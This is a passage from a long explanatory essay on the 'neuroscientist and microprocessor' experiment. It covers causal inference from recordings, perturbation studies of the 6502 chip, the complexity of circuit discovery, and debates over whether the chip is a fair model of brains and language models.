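The chip supports this conclusion about explanation, but it doesn't show that interventions are useless. Anderson and Sternberg point out that researchers studying daily biological rhythms spent years on oscillating genes and proteins that merely followed the body's clock. Then Konopka and Benzer discovered the *per* genes, which are central to the clock. Anderson and Sternberg call tests of necessity and sufficiency "a critical first step, not a solution".

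Jonas and Kording did this step crudely. Their lesions included the five transistors that had looked tuned to brightness. They could have checked whether the picture became lighter or darker, but they tested only whether a frame appeared.

### Sorting transistors by their wiring

The wiring analysis came from an earlier project. Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, developed a statistical model that sorts neurons into types, mainly by how they connect. It assumes that every unit belongs to one hidden type and that the chance of a connection between two units depends only on their types and the distance d between them. In the version they describe in detail, the chance is

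p = b + (a − b) / (1 + e^((d − μ)/λ))

Here a and b are the highest and lowest possible chances of a connection, μ is the distance at which the chance is halfway between them, and λ determines how gradually it falls. Each pair of types has its own μ and λ. A program then searches for the types and values that best account for the actual wiring, and it also infers the number of types. Two units can be the same type without being connected to each other, as long as they connect to the rest of the circuit in similar ways.

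The method did well on real nervous tissue. It sorted 950 cells from a mouse retina into types that closely matched the broad classes anatomists recognise, although it missed many finer distinctions. For the retina, the model also used the depth of the cells and their synapses.

Jonas and Kording then applied the method to a region of the 6502 that contains three registers, called X, Y and S. Because each transistor has three terminals, they described the wiring with six tables, one for each way of linking two different terminals. The resulting groups made sense to someone who knows circuits:

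- One group contained clocked transistors, which help to store data from one step to the next.
- Two groups had a terminal connected to ground and served mostly as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1.
- Another group controlled when the three registers take data from a shared bus or put data on it.
- Jonas and Kording labelled a further group as controlling the ALU.

In 2015, Jonas and Kording presented these groups as types "recognizable to computer architects". Two years later, they called the same result "superficially impressive" and said that it came nowhere near an understanding of how the processor works. The two judgements are compatible. The program found real groups, but Jonas and Kording used the chip's original schematics to identify them. A neuroscientist with the same output from an unknown brain would have had only a few unlabelled clusters.

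The word "type" is also misleading, because all 3,510 switching transistors are physically of one type. An inverter's transistor differs from one that controls a bus only in its place in the circuit, whereas types of neuron often differ in shape and chemistry. The clusters reflect a mixture of local and chip-wide wiring.

This objection is weaker for brains, because their cells do come in different types. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, which maps about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, reports that connectivity can identify cell types that are difficult to tell apart by shape. But even a correct list of types doesn't explain how the cells compute. A linguist could sort the words of an unknown language into something like nouns and verbs by looking at which words occur together, and still be unable to read a sentence.

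Jonas and Kording could not have simulated the chip without its wiring diagram, so they do not conclude that such diagrams are useless. They object that the available algorithms for inferring function from anatomy do little more than sort cells into types. Chip engineers recover functions from netlists because they know what a logic gate is and look for gates.

### What would have helped

Of the remedies they discuss, Jonas and Kording describe control over the program in the most detail. An experimenter would learn far more from lesions if the chip repeated a single operation of the experimenter's choosing. For example, the experimenter could study the same lesion that produced a "Donkey Kong transistor" in the example above by running thousands of additions on the damaged adder and comparing the answers with the correct ones. The answers would be right whenever the fourth column produces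 no carry and exactly 16 too low whenever it does, which points almost directly to the missing carry.

Experimenters don't have this kind of control with animals. Jonas and Kording consider it extremely difficult or impossible to find behaviours that require only a single aspect of the brain. Breaking larger pieces is easier, and disabling the console's whole graphics chip might well show roughly where different functions are located. They don't count this as understanding, because locating a function is only the earliest step towards knowing how it works.

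A better theory would also have helped. Jonas and Kording write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. This would take a good grasp of binary numbers and a way to control the inputs and outputs of one part of the chip, much as physiologists study a slice of brain tissue in a dish. It is hard to know what to look for in a brain because the number of possible models is enormous. Jonas and Kording also hope for analysis methods that search explicitly for hierarchy or combine data from several processors.

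The paper's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* makes it sound like a defeat for the whole profession. Jonas and Kording write that the problem is not that neuroscientists could not understand a microprocessor, but that "they would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". They are more cautious about brains, saying that current analyses "may fall short" however much data researchers collect. Jonas says the project's goal was to highlight some of the deficiencies of these analyses. The experiment did not test whether neuroscientists could understand the chip by any means they liked. Given that freedom, they could write their own test programs for the simulated chip and look for an adder.

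## When recordings can reveal causes: theory and a test on the chip

The Granger analysis of the chip inferred three correct causal links and one false one, and nothing in the recordings showed which one was false. Longer recordings might not have helped, because two different systems can produce the same data. Much of the theory of causal inference is about identifiability, which is whether the available data could single out one explanation.

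### Two systems with the same recordings

Granger causality compares two predictions of a signal Y. One uses only Y's own past, and the other also uses the past of a second signal, X. If the errors of these predictions have variances V₁ and V₂, the strength of the link from X to Y is

G = ln(V₁ / V₂)

When X's past doesn't help, the variances are equal and G is 0.

Suppose that in System A, X is pure noise. At every time step it takes a new random value, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Y copies the value that X had one step earlier and adds independent noise e, also with a variance of 1:

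Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Y's own past doesn't help predict Y, because X and e are both new at every step. The best guess is 0, and the error has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Adding X's past makes it possible to predict everything except e, which leaves a variance of 1. So G = ln 2, or about 0.69. In the other direction, Y's past doesn't help predict X, so G is 0. The analysis correctly gives an arrow from X to Y.

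In System B, X has no effect on Y. A third signal, Z, which nobody records, is also pure noise. It drives X after one step and Y after two:

Xₜ = Zₜ₋₁

Yₜ = Zₜ₋₂ + eₜ

Since Zₜ₋₂ equals Xₜ₋₁, Y is again the previous value of X plus noise. G is again 0.69 from X to Y and 0 from Y to X, but this time X does not cause Y. The recordings of X and Y have the same statistics in both systems, so any method that uses only these recordings must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one.

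A single intervention distinguishes the two systems. If an experimenter sets X to 5, the next value of Y will be 5 on average in System A. In System B it will still be 0 on average, because Y depends on Z, which the experimenter hasn't changed.

### Cancelled effects, missed moments and sums

Recordings can hide a real causal link, as well as suggest a false one when there is a hidden common cause. Suppose an unheated house would be as cold as the air outside, and a perfect thermostat makes the boiler add exactly enough warmth to keep the house at 20 degrees. The boiler adds 15 degrees when it is 5 degrees outside and 8 degrees when it is 12. The indoor temperature never changes, so it shows no correlation with the boiler's output, although the boiler keeps the house warm. The boiler's output correlates perfectly with the outdoor temperature, which it doesn't affect.

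Most methods for inferring causes from data assume that effects don't cancel in this way, an assumption known as faithfulness. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024), a review that Kording co-wrote, lists faithfulness among several assumptions that real data often violate. It is risky to assume for living things, because they regulate many of their own processes.

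Slow recording can hide links too. If someone records System A only at even-numbered steps, the recording misses the value of X at step 9, which the value of Y at step 10 depends on. The recorded values of X and Y are therefore unrelated, and G is 0. Functional MRI, which measures blood flow in the brain, typically takes about one measurement per second, while neurons influence one another within thousandths of a second.

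A summed signal such as an LFP loses information even if the recording is fast and free of noise. The sum of two cells' activity is the same whichever cell drives the other. The sum also doesn't show how much of the activity comes from outside the circuit. Suppose a regional signal takes the values 8, 4, 2 and 1. A circuit that receives no input and keeps half its activity at each step would produce this sequence. So would a circuit that keeps none of its activity and receives inputs of 4, 2 and 1 after the first step.

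Real data leave the same ambiguity. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a network model to a few summary measures of activity in the motor cortex, a brain area that controls movement. Networks with no connections among their own neurons fitted about as well as networks with strong ones, because differences in external input made up for the differences in wiring.

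### When observation is enough

Recordings reveal causes when the analyst has other grounds for ruling out the alternatives. If there are no hidden causes, feedback loops or cancelling effects, correlations narrow down which signals cause which. For example, a boiler may be off because the gas supply has failed or because the thermostat has switched it off. These two causes are generally unrelated, but if the boiler is off and the gas is on, the thermostat must be responsible. When two signals are unrelated until the analyst takes a third into account, both are usually causes of the third, so the analyst can infer the direction of both effects.

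Other patterns remain ambiguous. Suppose A, B and C are all correlated, but A no longer helps predict C once the analyst knows B. A may drive B, which drives C, or C may drive B, which drives A, or B may drive both A and C. Brouillard and colleagues explain that, without further assumptions, even unlimited observations can at best identify a group of possible causal diagrams.

An analyst who knows that the effect equals the cause plus independent noise can work out which of two variables is the cause. Suppose that X is the roll of a die and Y is X plus the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1. Whatever X is, Y is equally likely to be X or X + 1, so the noise looks the same for every value of X. The uncertainty about X, however, depends on Y. If Y is 7, X must be 6, but if Y is 4, X could be 3 or 4, so the analyst can infer that X is the cause. This method fails if X and the noise both follow bell-shaped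 (Gaussian) curves, because the two directions then look alike.

Knowing the form of the whole system helps even more. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* used a generalized linear model (GLM), which predicts each neuron's firing from a weighted sum of the other neurons' recent spikes. Under ideal conditions, the model recovered the wiring of 1,000 simulated neurons with random connections from their spikes, misclassifying less than 1 per cent of connections. The error stayed low in several less ideal cases.

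In artificial networks, unlike brains, researchers can read every activation and know the order in which the network calculates them, so they know that an earlier layer can affect a later one but not the reverse. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses this order to infer circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour and the links between them. Its method, CircuitLasso, uses regression to estimate how well some activations predict others. Whether this takes less computing time than intervening depends partly on how many components the researchers include.

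Finally, an outside event can sometimes replace a deliberate intervention. A power cut that stops the boiler on a random evening is as informative as switching it off on purpose. Neurons offer a subtler natural experiment, because a neuron's input sometimes barely reaches the threshold for a spike and sometimes barely misses it. If researchers can measure that input, they can compare these nearly identical moments, and a difference in what other neurons do next is probably an effect of the spike.

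Recordings from brains seldom meet the conditions for the other approaches. Brouillard and colleagues point out that researchers record at most thousands of neurons out of many billions, so the possible hidden causes far outnumber the recorded signals. Brains are also full of feedback loops. Success on artificial data is weak evidence that a method will work under these conditions. In some artificial datasets, an analyst can recover the order of causes and effects just by sorting the signals by their variance. Brouillard and colleagues also reviewed 167 papers on causal discovery and found that fewer than one in ten checked whether the inferred diagram predicted the effects of interventions.

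### False links even when nothing is hidden

Methods that infer wiring from activity can make errors even when every neuron is recorded and none are hidden. Das and Fiete (2020) showed this in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* by simulating networks whose wiring they knew and giving the methods unlimited data from every neuron. Even sophisticated methods tended to infer connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but not connected.

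The neurons formed a ring, and each had the same pattern of connections to its neighbours. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes how Das and Fiete kept this pattern but varied the strength of the connections. The ring behaved like a sensory circuit, which mostly follows its input, when the connections were weak, and like a memory circuit, which sustains activity by itself, when they were strong. With strong connections, activity patterns spread around the ring, so distant neurons fired together without being directly connected.

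If neuron A drives both B and C, a good method should attribute the correlation between B and C to A and draw no arrow between them. According to Das and Fiete, this fails when the method's model differs from the way the network really works. As an invented example, suppose that A takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and that B and C both respond with its square (0, 1 and 4). A method that allows only weighted sums cannot predict C exactly from A, but it can from B. It therefore draws a false arrow from B to C and leaves out the true one from A.

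No model matches a brain exactly, and the stronger the correlations between neurons, the more easily an effect can be attributed to the wrong one. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) sums this up as "correlations hurt causation". Das and Fiete propose a mild intervention as a remedy. The experimenter suppresses the whole circuit's activity with a simple signal and records just afterwards, before the usual patterns re-form. With enough such data, Das and Fiete expect even simple correlations to give better estimates than sophisticated methods give with ordinary recordings.

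Better models also reduce the error. Yoon (2025), in *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses*, simulated a similar ring of 100 neurons for eight minutes. A GLM again found false links, and its inferred weights had an error of 0.244 on a scale where 0 is perfect. A more flexible neural network, trained only to predict the next spikes, reduced this to 0.061. Yoon helped the network by building in the assumption that connections are equally strong in both directions, which is true of the ring but not of brains in general. Still, the result shows that some of the false links came from the GLM, not from a lack of information in the spikes.

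### Perturbing every distinct transistor

The 6502 allows a harder test, because researchers can perturb its transistors and compare the real effects with what the recordings suggest. Wang and Kording did this in 320 successive periods of 128 half-clocks each. In the middle of each period, they perturbed each transistor that had a distinct trace, one at a time, and compared the other transistors with an undisturbed run. If perturbing transistor i changed transistor j within the next half-clock, they recorded a causal link from i to j. They chose this short window to exclude most indirect effects, and divided each half-clock into 30 steps to separate causes from effects in time.

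They could not read these links off the netlist because it lists connections without their direction. In the first period they found only about 300 causal links among the 36,000 pairs. Links were rarer in most of the run, with about 200 among at least 160,000 pairs in a typical period.

Wang and Kording then asked whether a program could learn to recognise causal links from ordinary recordings. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to estimate from the traces of two transistors the probability that the first affects the second. The training data came from one half of the chip, the first 1,755 transistors, and the perturbation results served as the correct answers. For the test, they gave it only undisturbed recordings of the other half, from periods not in the training data.

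They compared it with four standard methods:

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Mutual information | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Granger causality | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Learned method | 0.97 | 0.48 |

These are averages over five periods of Donkey Kong. Mutual information measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another. VAR-LiNGAM uses non-Gaussian noise, much as the die and coin example did.

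### Why a good score can mean mostly false links

All five methods score each pair, and the analyst chooses a threshold above which a pair counts as a link. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen causal pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-causal pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. Plain correlation scores well on this measure.

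AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is stricter. Precision is the share of reported links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the method reports. As the analyst lowers the threshold, recall rises and precision usually falls. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

The two measures diverge when causes are rare. Take 36,000 pairs with 300 real links, and a method that finds 90 per cent of the real links and wrongly reports only 10 per cent of the other pairs:

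Real links reported: 0.9 × 300 = 270

False links reported: 0.1 × 35,700 = 3,570

Precision: 270 / 3,840 ≈ 0.07

If the method gives only these yes-or-no answers, its AUROC is 0.9, yet 93 per cent of the links it reports are false. For half of them to be real, it would have to find the same 270 real links while wrongly reporting no more than 270 of the 35,700 unlinked pairs, or about 0.8 per cent.

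Correlation contains information about causes, since its AUPRC of 0.13 is far above the roughly 0.008 that guessing would give at this rate. But most arrows in a diagram drawn from the correlations would still be false, partly because correlation is the same in both directions. Where influence runs only one way, at most half of the arrows can be right.

The learned method did much better, though an AUPRC of 0.48 still implies many false links. In one period with unusually many causal links, when the standard methods failed, its AUROC was 0.93, while correlation's fell to 0.62. Without further training, it reached an AUPRC of 0.44 on Pitfall and 0.49 on Space Invaders, so it had learned more than patterns specific to one game. When Wang and Kording shifted the effect to before its cause, the method no longer detected a link.

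The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. Wang and Kording ran them on one pair of transistors at a time, because methods that analyze all the transistors together would have taken too long. A pairwise test cannot account for the influence of a third transistor. But the transformer was also given only pairs, so its advantage must come from what it had learned about this chip.

### Influence that comes and goes

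The perturbations also showed that a transistor's effects on the rest of the chip change from moment to moment. When Wang and Kording perturbed transistor 452 at half-clock 960, it affected many other transistors, but at half-clocks 704 and 832 it affected few or almost none. It can affect so many because it directly influences a transistor connected to a wire that helps synchronize the rest of the chip. Transistor 134 affected nothing at half-clock 960, although it has wires leading to other transistors.

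This is expected in a circuit built from logic gates. The output of an AND gate follows input A while input B is 1, but changing A has no effect while B is 0, even though the wire from A is still there. A wiring diagram therefore shows which influences are possible, and a perturbation shows which of them are active at that moment.

Periods with more than 400 causal links tended to recur at every third perturbation. Wang and Kording suspect a hidden common cause, the Atari's graphics chip, which interacts with the processor but which they left out of their analysis. A loop in the program could also produce this pattern. Successive perturbations were 64 clock cycles apart, so if the program was repeating a 12-cycle loop, they would have hit the loop at three points in turn. The counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

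### The price of labels and the limits of a map

The learned method can work without interventions only after it has been trained on their results. To get those results, Wang and Kording had to perturb half of the chip many thousands of times. With only one period of training data, the AUPRC fell to about 0.25. They acknowledge that neither neuroscience nor medicine has large datasets that combine ordinary recordings with known effects of perturbations, and they call for projects to produce some.

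The two halves of the chip also resemble each other far more than two brains or two species might. They share a clock, a program and a single type of switch. Wang and Kording's tests on other simulated systems suggest that this similarity matters a lot. On simulated fMRI data similar to its training data, a version of the method reached an AUPRC of 0.97, against 0.47 for correlation. On a simulation with very different dynamics, it scored 0.31, below correlation's 0.41. On simulated gene networks, with few real links to learn from, it reached only 0.04 to 0.06.

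Even a perfect result would have been only a causal map. For one column of the adder, the map would show arrows from the two digits and the carry to the sum digit. The same three arrows would appear for any of the 218 rules by which three binary inputs can determine one output so that every input matters. The adder uses only one of these rules, S = A XOR B XOR C. To find it, a researcher would have to record the output for all eight combinations of inputs, and would still need to recognise the rule as a step in addition.

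### How many interventions would it take?

Identifying only the causal map takes a moderate number of experiments. According to Brouillard and colleagues, if there are no hidden causes, loops or cancelling effects, intervening on every variable except one is enough to identify the whole map, and fewer interventions often suffice. For the chip's switching transistors, that would mean at most 3,509 interventions.

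Questions about groups of parts are much harder. Jonas and Kording lesioned single transistors, which took 3,510 lesions per game. Testing every pair would have taken 6.2 million, and every group of three 7.2 billion. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, studied questions like how to find the smallest group of neurons that can produce a behaviour when all the others are silent. A large number of possible groups doesn't by itself make such a question hard. Navigation software, for example, quickly finds the shortest route between two cities even though there are vast numbers of possible routes.

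Ramaswamy's proof rules out a similar shortcut here. It covers six questions about which groups of neurons are sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. For each, Ramaswamy concludes that no general method can avoid a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, unless P = NP. Most computer scientists do not believe that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Strictly, P ≠ NP rules out only methods whose work grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons, and proving exponential growth requires a stronger assumption. The difficulty remains even if researchers know the full connectome or have an exact simulation that they can manipulate at will.

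Animals also don't live long enough for the experiments. An 80-year life allows about 2.5 billion experiments at one per second, far fewer than the number of neurons in a human brain. Ramaswamy finds that in most species of interest, an animal has more neurons than seconds in its life.

The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular brain is this hard to understand. Engineers understand the 6502, for example, without having tested every group of transistors, because they can rely on its division into gates and modules. A general method has to work for any arrangement of parts. Ramaswamy recommends looking for types of circuit that are easier to understand, but the circuits in the proof are simple, so he doubts that more complex ones will be easy.

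Full access to an artificial network doesn't remove the obstacle either. Adolfi et al. (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found that many questions about circuits are computationally intractable, and that some are intractable even to approximate.

Researchers can still quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, a less demanding target. This is a group of parts that is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one part that the group needs to produce it. The experimenter lists all the parts and disables the first half. If the behaviour survives, the experimenter disables more of the list, and if it fails, less. Each test halves the remaining range, until the experimenter finds a point where disabling one more part stops the behaviour. This takes about 12 tests for 3,510 transistors, and Ramaswamy estimates about 40 for a brain with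 100 billion neurons.

Such a circuit can include many useless parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a small network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network combines the components' outputs with XOR, and the result always equals x₂.

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ each |
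| v₆ | 0 |

The first five components form a quasi-minimal circuit, since they give the right answer and fail without v₁. A stricter search requires that removing any single component cause a failure, and it can stop at v₁, v₂ and v₃. Hadad and colleagues show that the number of tests this search needs may grow with the square of the number of components. That three-component circuit is still too large, because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other and an experimenter could remove both together. Together, v₂ and v₄ also give the right answer, though neither can alone. The smallest circuit is v₁ alone, which passes on x₂.

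## Is a microprocessor a fair test?

When Jonas presented the chip results at an MIT workshop, some people told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier. Others, he told Science News, said he was taking the analogy much too far and "attacking a straw man". Problems such as hidden common causes can mislead an analyst studying any system. But the methods' failures on the chip are evidence about brains or trained networks only if the chip resembles them in the ways that affect how the methods perform.

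### Noise, redundancy and evolution

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He told Science News that a brain can respond differently to the same situation, whereas engineers want a computer to respond identically every time. Brains have circuits that can take over when others fail, and their connections change whenever they learn. They evolved over millions of years, while a small team designed the 6502 to its own specifications. Sejnowski concluded that nobody should expect methods for understanding one to work for the other.

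Jonas and Kording accept these differences and add others, such as that neurons are much slower than transistors, work in parallel on a far larger scale and have many more inputs. They reply that many of the differences make the chip easier to analyze. It is small and deterministic, it has one type of transistor while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and experimenters can manipulate any part of it. A method that fails on the chip is unlikely to do better on a brain, where there is more noise and experimenters have less access.

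This is a good answer on noise and size, but a method might also rely on a property that brains have and chips lack, and redundancy may be one. Suppose that 100 neurons carry the same signal, each with its own noise. Adding up their activity averages out the noise. The eight wires that carry a byte, however, each carry a different digit, so adding them up destroys information. The digits of 3, 5 and 6 in binary all sum to 2, and those of 70 of the 256 possible bytes sum to 4. A regional sum such as an LFP could therefore be more informative in a brain than on the chip, provided that neighbouring neurons carry similar signals. However, Jonas and Kording point out that neighbouring cells are very diverse even in the primary visual cortex.

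Redundancy has the opposite effect on lesion studies, which are harder to interpret when other circuits compensate for the damage.

The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* raises the possibility that brains are not computers at all. It cites an essay by Robert Epstein, who argues that brains neither process information nor store memories. If Epstein is right, the chip is a poor model of a brain, but that wouldn't make the standard analyses sound. Researchers who find a tuned neuron often conclude that it represents something, which would be a mistake if brains don't process information.

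### Hardware without the program

The 6502 is a general-purpose machine, and whatever is specific to Donkey Kong is in the program. The blog SelfAwarePatterns develops this objection in *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Is that a relevant question?* Software is a second layer of machinery, often as complicated as the hardware it runs on. The lesions left the software intact, so searching the processor for game-specific transistors meant searching the wrong layer.

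The blog's author expects brains to be different from microprocessors because brains are slow. Electronic hardware is roughly a million times faster than a nervous system, so engineers can build one general machine and leave the rest to software. With slow components, they would have to build most functions into the hardware. Sejnowski similarly says that in the brain "the software is the hardware". The blog's author also cites 150 years of neurological cases in which damage to a particular region very often caused the loss of a particular function.

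According to the post, Jonas replies that nobody can be sure the brain has no large software layer. This is true but leaves the neurological cases unexplained. A stronger reply is that those cases involve much larger lesions. A stroke can destroy many millions of neurons, while the chip experiment disabled one switch at a time. Larger lesions on the console might also cause specific losses.

The objection still holds for one part of the experiment, the lesion tests. The blog's author compares them to damaging someone's brain and then testing only whether the person can play Donkey Kong. Perhaps half of the lesions would leave the person unable to play any video game, and many others would have no effect, much as happened with the chip. A fairer test of a general-purpose processor would measure general functions, such as adding or loading a number.

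This criticism applies most to the lesions and the brightness tuning curves, because both depended on what the games displayed. The analyses that produced the regional rhythms, the Granger arrows and the six components related the chip's activity only to itself or to other signals on the chip, so their shortcomings need another explanation.

Language models are also general-purpose to some extent. A trained model can use the same weights to translate a letter or correct a computer program, depending on the text the user supplies. A part that seems specific to translation may do a more general job that translation requires.

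### Sealed layers and gradual learning

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by the neuroscientist Petrucco, raises the objection that matters most for artificial networks such as LLMs (large language models, the networks behind chatbots). Engineers build computers in layers and deliberately hide the internals of each layer from the others. Game programmers and transistor designers can ignore each other's work as long as the interface between the layers stays the same. Nothing in this design makes the activity of an individual transistor track what happens on the screen.

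Learning in brains and artificial networks has to improve a working system in small steps and cannot redesign one part from scratch behind a fixed interface. Petrucco suspects that this ties internal activity more closely to the outside world than in a microprocessor. Petrucco mentions neurons that respond to a particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, and the many interpretable units that researchers have found in language models. Jonas and Kording found nothing comparable in the chip.

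The way researchers train networks gives this argument some support. In gradient descent, the standard method, a program measures the network's total error, L, and changes each weight, w, slightly in the direction that reduces it:

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error rises as w increases, and η sets the step size. Each weight changes according to its effect on the final error, so training adapts every part of the network to the task. The 6502's adder, by contrast, has to add correctly for every program.

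But gradient descent rewards only good outputs. It doesn't require any single unit to match something that a person would recognise. Suppose a network needs the temperature, T, and the humidity, H, to make a forecast. It could have one unit for each. It could also have one unit with the activation T + H and another with T − H, from which the next layer can recover both:

T = ½ [(T + H) + (T − H)]

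H = ½ [(T + H) − (T − H)]

If the units pass on these sums unchanged, the two versions make the same forecasts with the same errors. Tuning curves would show a temperature unit in the first version and only mixed responses in the second. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property out of a network's activity, could distinguish hot from cold in both because it can combine units.

Petrucco's argument therefore gives a reason to expect that information about the world will be easy to find in a trained network, though not always in single units. It gives much less reason to think that the network uses the information a researcher finds. In the robot experiment by Marom and colleagues, the total spike count identified the correct eye, but the steering program never used that count. If learning spreads information about the environment widely through a system, such unused signals may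 be more common in that system than on a chip.

The comparison is also uneven because it sets one project by two people against years of work by two fields. Much of that work used interventions, such as stimulating brains with small currents or turning a network's units up and down, rather than recordings alone. The result also depends on which variable the recordings are compared with. A processor deals directly with instructions and data, not pixels, and the eight bits of the accumulator perfectly track the number it holds.

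Petrucco presents the explanation as a guess. Petrucco concedes that people understand a microprocessor much better than a language model, but the claim is about what a newcomer could learn by watching each one run. Petrucco thinks nobody has a thorough mechanistic account of either brains or language models. The overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that current explanations typically cover only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

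Cleanly separated layers help an analyst who has found them, who can then understand an adder without knowing which game is running. A trained network may have no such boundaries. Its activity could then be easier to relate to the world than a chip's, but its mechanism could be harder to take apart. Jonas and Kording thought the difficulty of understanding deep networks was a bad sign for neuroscience if brains learn by anything like gradient descent.

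Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, applies the chip's lesson to AI without any such allowance. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 175 billion parameters, some 50 million times the number of switching transistors in the 6502. Seol argues that if complete knowledge of the small system wasn't enough, adding complexity cannot help. Seol also argues that probes and activation patching both repeat the mistake of finding correlations in a system without a theory of its structure. But activation patching is an intervention. It copies internal activity from one run of a network into another to see whether the output changes, so it can expose a signal that the network doesn't use. Seol's point about the missing theory is stronger, because the result of an intervention doesn't by itself describe what the altered part computes.

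The chip experiment's lesson applies most clearly to neural networks where the methods are the same. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a linear probe as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of reading information out of brain scans. Finding information with either method doesn't show whether the system uses it. The experiment also found few meaningful signals in the chip, but that result is a weaker guide to trained networks, because Petrucco gives a plausible reason to expect more of them there.

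### Naive methods and a missing experiment

Jonas and Kording themselves called their use of the methods naïve. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points out that they did not run an experiment that directly stimulated small groups of parts.

The example comes from a study of larval zebrafish by Vladimirov and colleagues. They moved a striped pattern beneath each fish, which swam to hold its position, and recorded activity from nearly all the neurons in its brain. They then used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons with similar tuning. The effects varied, and destroying one area that researchers thought important for swimming made the fish swim more often. In further experiments, they stimulated small groups of neurons and mapped which others became active.

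Benster sketches how this approach could work on a chip. An experimenter who varies the voltages on a single transistor soon learns that it is a switch. By doing the same with a handful of transistors, the experimenter finds the logic gates, and can then set the inputs of a larger circuit, such as an adder, and read its outputs. Knowing the function of every module and the wiring diagram, the experimenter could describe the chip hierarchically, as an engineer would.

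The number of tests is manageable for a small module. A one-bit adder has eight combinations of inputs, and an eight-bit adder, which receives two bytes and a carry, has 2¹⁷ = 131,072. At one combination per clock cycle, Jonas and Kording's simulator could try all the eight-bit adder's combinations in a little over two minutes.

The hard part is knowing which transistors make up the adder and which wires are its inputs. On a chip, the experimenter can look for these boundaries in the wiring. Benster acknowledges that nobody knows what the modules of a brain are, or whether a brain can be described as a hierarchy.

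Benster also says that lesions have subtle effects in brains, while a damaged computer either crashes or runs. The chip experiment is poor evidence for this contrast because it recorded only whether the first frame appeared.

The charge of naivety limits what the experiment shows about neuroscience as a whole, but it supports Jonas and Kording's proposal to use processors as a test bench for better methods. Petrucco's argument suggests that a method exploiting the effects of learning could fail on a chip and still work on a brain. Such a method would need to be tested on a trained system whose workings are known.

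### The defenders' case

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Science News that the study expressed something most thoughtful people believed but hadn't said out loud. He said researchers can attribute functions to different brain areas without understanding how the brain computes. He expects some large datasets to be a waste of time and the right ones to be useful.

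The lesson has also reached other fields. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of gene regulation in single cells, describes a similar situation, in which research has revealed a great deal about development and disease but often hasn't provided a satisfying mechanism. It recommends combining large-scale measurements with large-scale perturbations.

Such agreement shows that the conclusion seemed right to people who use these methods, but not that the analogy is sound. Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, makes an argument that doesn't need the analogy to be close. He writes that brains are nothing like computers and that it would be deeply misleading to use one as a model of the other, but he wants to apply the way engineers understand computers to the brain.

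No engineer can think about trillions of transistors at once, so engineers use a hierarchy of descriptions, each simpler and more approximate than the one below it. "Add 3 to the accumulator" is a high-level description of the addition that put 38 in memory, and a lower-level description would give the gates and carries. The hierarchy works because engineers can translate between levels. Coward says they can do this because every level involves the same two kinds of process: instructions and the reading or writing of data.

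According to Coward, the modules of computers and brains do not correspond to the abilities that a user or psychologist would list. Remembering a particular event, for instance, involves many areas of the cortex as well as the hippocampus, the thalamus and several other structures. This makes it less likely that lesions will reveal a separate place for each ability.

Coward also explains why large-scale signals reveal so little about computation. Models of brain activity that treat all the neurons in a group as more or less identical have reproduced the EEG patterns of seizures and anaesthesia, but no specific cognitive process. Engineers can use similar equations to model a computer's heat flow or electrical noise, but not to design its functions, because those depend on exactly how each transistor is connected.

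For the brain, Coward proposes two other basic processes, detecting conditions and recommending behaviours, which he traces from whole structures down to synapses. This part is much less secure, because an engineer can check each translation between levels against a working circuit, but nobody has a comparable way to check an account of the brain.

### How engineers recover a chip's function

Some engineers specialise in working out what a chip does by examining it, for example to check that a manufacturer has not added hidden circuits. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 publications on such hardware reverse engineering. The failure of neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor would mean little if nobody could do this.

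Engineers first recover a netlist from photographs, much as the Visual6502 team did. Researchers call the result a "sea of gates", and the engineers then try to work out the structure the original designers intended.

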